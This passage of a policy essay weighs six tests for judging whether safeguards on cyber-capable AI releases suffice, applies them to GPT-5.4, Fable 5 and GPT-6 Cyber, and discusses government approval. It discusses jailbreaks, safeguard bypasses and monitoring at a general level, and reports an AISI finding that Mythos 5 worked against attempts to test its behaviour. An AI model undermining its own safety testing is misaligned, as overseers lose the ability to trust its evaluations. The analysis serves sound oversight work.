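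This test matters most in principle, because it counts the flaws that defenders would leave unrepaired without the model, but it is also the hardest to apply. Suppose a release saves defenders $200 million a year, but might lead to one attack that costs $50 billion. The release is worthwhile if the chance of that attack is 0.1% a year, which makes the expected loss $50 million, but not if the chance is 1%, which makes it $500 million. A year without such an attack would hardly help to distinguish the two cases, since it would be likely in both.

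OpenAI's point about GPT-5.6 suggests that the benefit may be large, but OpenAI doesn't quantify the benefit or the harm. The harm may also fall on people who don't benefit. OpenAI earns the subscription fees, while a town waterworks that never used the model might have to pay for the damage.

### Outsiders have confirmed a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's framework gives three claims that could support a safety case on misuse: users can't get the dangerous help, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. The case for a public release would rely mainly on the first two claims, and the case for a cyber-permissive model mainly on the last two. A safety case should also include the conditions that would make it invalid. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance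 Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

To pass this test, the developer has to give outsiders the whole argument and enough access to try to refute it. That is more demanding than hiring people to look for jailbreaks. For example, a red team might find that the classifiers are strong without learning that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends.

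Testers can't prove that safeguards never fail. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would need about 3,000 attempts in a row to fail to be 95% confident that this chance was below 1 in 1,000. Real attackers learn from each attempt and try new methods, so even 3,000 failures would be weak evidence about an attack that none of the testers thought of. Results also depend on who does the testing, as AISI's quick progress against Fable 5 showed.

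The developer usually chooses the testers and decides how to present their findings. For example, Simula thought Anthropic's system card played down some declines in safety. One of these, Simula reports, was AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This should make the reviews more independent, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

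### Failures are repaired within a set time

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, a developer can promise to notice and repair them quickly. It would need to publish a time limit and show from its records how often it met that limit. OpenAI's framework lists the time taken to patch a newly known jailbreak as one possible measure of safeguards, along with target times for the staff who review warnings, but it doesn't set the times. The incident section of the Frontier Governance Framework describes how OpenAI investigates and contains failures, but it doesn't set a time limit for repairs either.

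This test is attractive because outsiders could check it without learning how the safeguards work. In the $30,000 jailbreak example, an attacker who writes one exploit a day would start to profit on the fourth day, so the developer would have three days to block the jailbreak.

A time limit for repairing jailbreaks usually starts when the developer learns of the jailbreak, which may be months after an attacker found it. A developer with poor monitoring could have an excellent repair record because it discovers so few failures. Repairing a jailbreak also doesn't remove the exploits people have already written with it. A time limit is therefore much more useful if the developer also hires testers to use jailbreaks it doesn't know about and measures how long its monitoring takes to detect them.

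### The tests applied to three releases

The table applies all six tests to GPT-5.4 with its ordinary safeguards in April, Fable 5 at its launch in June, and GPT-6 Cyber at its launch to selected customers in November. "Not shown" means the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the test was met.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meaningful uplift | Not shown: it beat other public models at exploits with filters off, and OpenAI gave no safeguard results in April | Not shown: weaker models matched the Amazon results, but the bypass may not have had a trial on harder targets | Not met: OpenAI built it to give users more help than public models do |
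| Breaking the safeguards costs too much | Not shown: no published cost, though AISI broke the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.5 | Not shown: AISI got single answers within hours, but the cost of a complete attack is unknown | Not shown: no published test of how hard it is to get or steal an approved account |
| Benefit exceeds harm | Not shown: plausible, but without an estimate | Not shown: it blocked much security work, so most of the benefit lay elsewhere | Not shown: clear benefits for Firefox, but no estimate of the risk |
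| Developer's own rule | Met, by OpenAI's own judgement | Not shown: the four thresholds described above don't cover hacking | Not shown: the 2025 framework doesn't define the Critical standard |
| Outsiders confirmed a safety case | Not shown: OpenAI's April announcement contained no such confirmation | Not shown: AISI was still testing at launch, and CAISI's praise comes through Anthropic | Not shown: Dragos tested the permissive models in a mock power plant, which covers only part of a case |
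| Repair within a set time | Not shown: OpenAI's April announcement gave no time limit | Not met: Amazon found the bypass, and the model stayed up until the government intervened | Not shown: no published detection or repair times |

The only "met" in the table is for the test that the developer grades. This doesn't mean that the releases were reckless. GPT-5.4 was the least capable of the three models and may well have passed most of the tests if OpenAI had published the evidence. Fable 5's weaknesses are easier to see than GPT-5.4's, partly because the public evidence for Fable 5 is much better.

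It is debatable whether the Fable 5 repair was a failure. Anthropic thought the bypass was harmless, and attackers couldn't use the model while it was offline. But Anthropic had not caught the bypass on its own, and the repaired model returned 20 days after Amazon called officials. An agreed time limit for repairs at each level of severity would have made it much easier to judge whether Anthropic acted quickly enough.

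GPT-6 Cyber fails the uplift test by design, because defenders want a model that can do what other models can't. The important tests for such a model are whether people who would misuse it can get an account and how quickly OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI has published the least about these two points.

### Who decides now

For most releases, the developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may go ahead without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and one of its committees can review it. Under this process, someone inside OpenAI has to put the objections in writing, but the people who make the final decision also want the product to succeed.

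On 2 June 2026, the American government issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. According to Anthropic, which had worked with officials for weeks as they developed the approach, the order set up a clearinghouse through which government bodies share information about software flaws. But the order evidently didn't settle when a model was safe enough to release, because ten days later the government used export controls against Fable 5.

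The June dispute led to closer cooperation. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that testers could examine both before a broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to help them. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to address security concerns early and avoid more delays. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the government's request. Delaying a broad release in this way is much less disruptive than recalling a model, because few people depend on it yet.

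CAISI does much of the government's technical testing, but its role in the final decision is unclear. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5, the reasons quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* were agreement across the government and American leadership in AI. A developer couldn't have learned from the statement what it had to show to get its next model approved.

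AISI has published more about its findings, and its testers have been among the most successful at breaking safeguards. But it works with developers by agreement and doesn't license models in Britain. Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5 while AISI was still working on a jailbreak.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They don't need official approval to release a model, but the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can show that they comply.

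OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Its threshold is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion would meet the first threshold but fall well short of the second, though OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address smaller harms. The lower threshold concerns the size of a disaster, and the Frontier Governance Framework's section on accepting risk gives no figure for the acceptable likelihood of one.

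### Official approval

The best argument for official approval is that a developer receives most of the income from a release while other people bear much of the risk. An official body could hold every developer to the same standard, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one. It could also use secret intelligence about attackers, which a company may never see.

Both companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It also wants the rules written into law and applied equally. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September OpenAI called for international standards that define good evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards. The companies have an interest in such rules, because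 approval would protect them from sudden recalls and might be expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic does say that the rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

The June suspension is also the best argument against official approval. The government acted without a published standard, and vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. Officials with a general power to approve models could make the same mistakes before every release. They could also favour companies they like, or reject any risky model because the public would blame them for an attack but not for flaws that went unrepaired without the model.

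Waiting for an official decision also harms defenders. In the basic version of the repair calculation, wide access leads to 1,000 more repairs a month than restriction does, so each month of delay would leave that many more flaws open. If wide access doesn't speed up repairs, as seems likely for open-source software, waiting harms defenders much less.

A law could deal with several of these problems by requiring published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and written reasons. Officials could then test a developer's safety case against those criteria instead of inventing a standard after the release. They could also distinguish between a public model and a permissive one for vetted users, which the June order didn't do.

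Open-weight models would be harder to deal with because officials can't recall them. OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover open models as well as closed ones, but a standard would make little difference unless it applied before a model was released.
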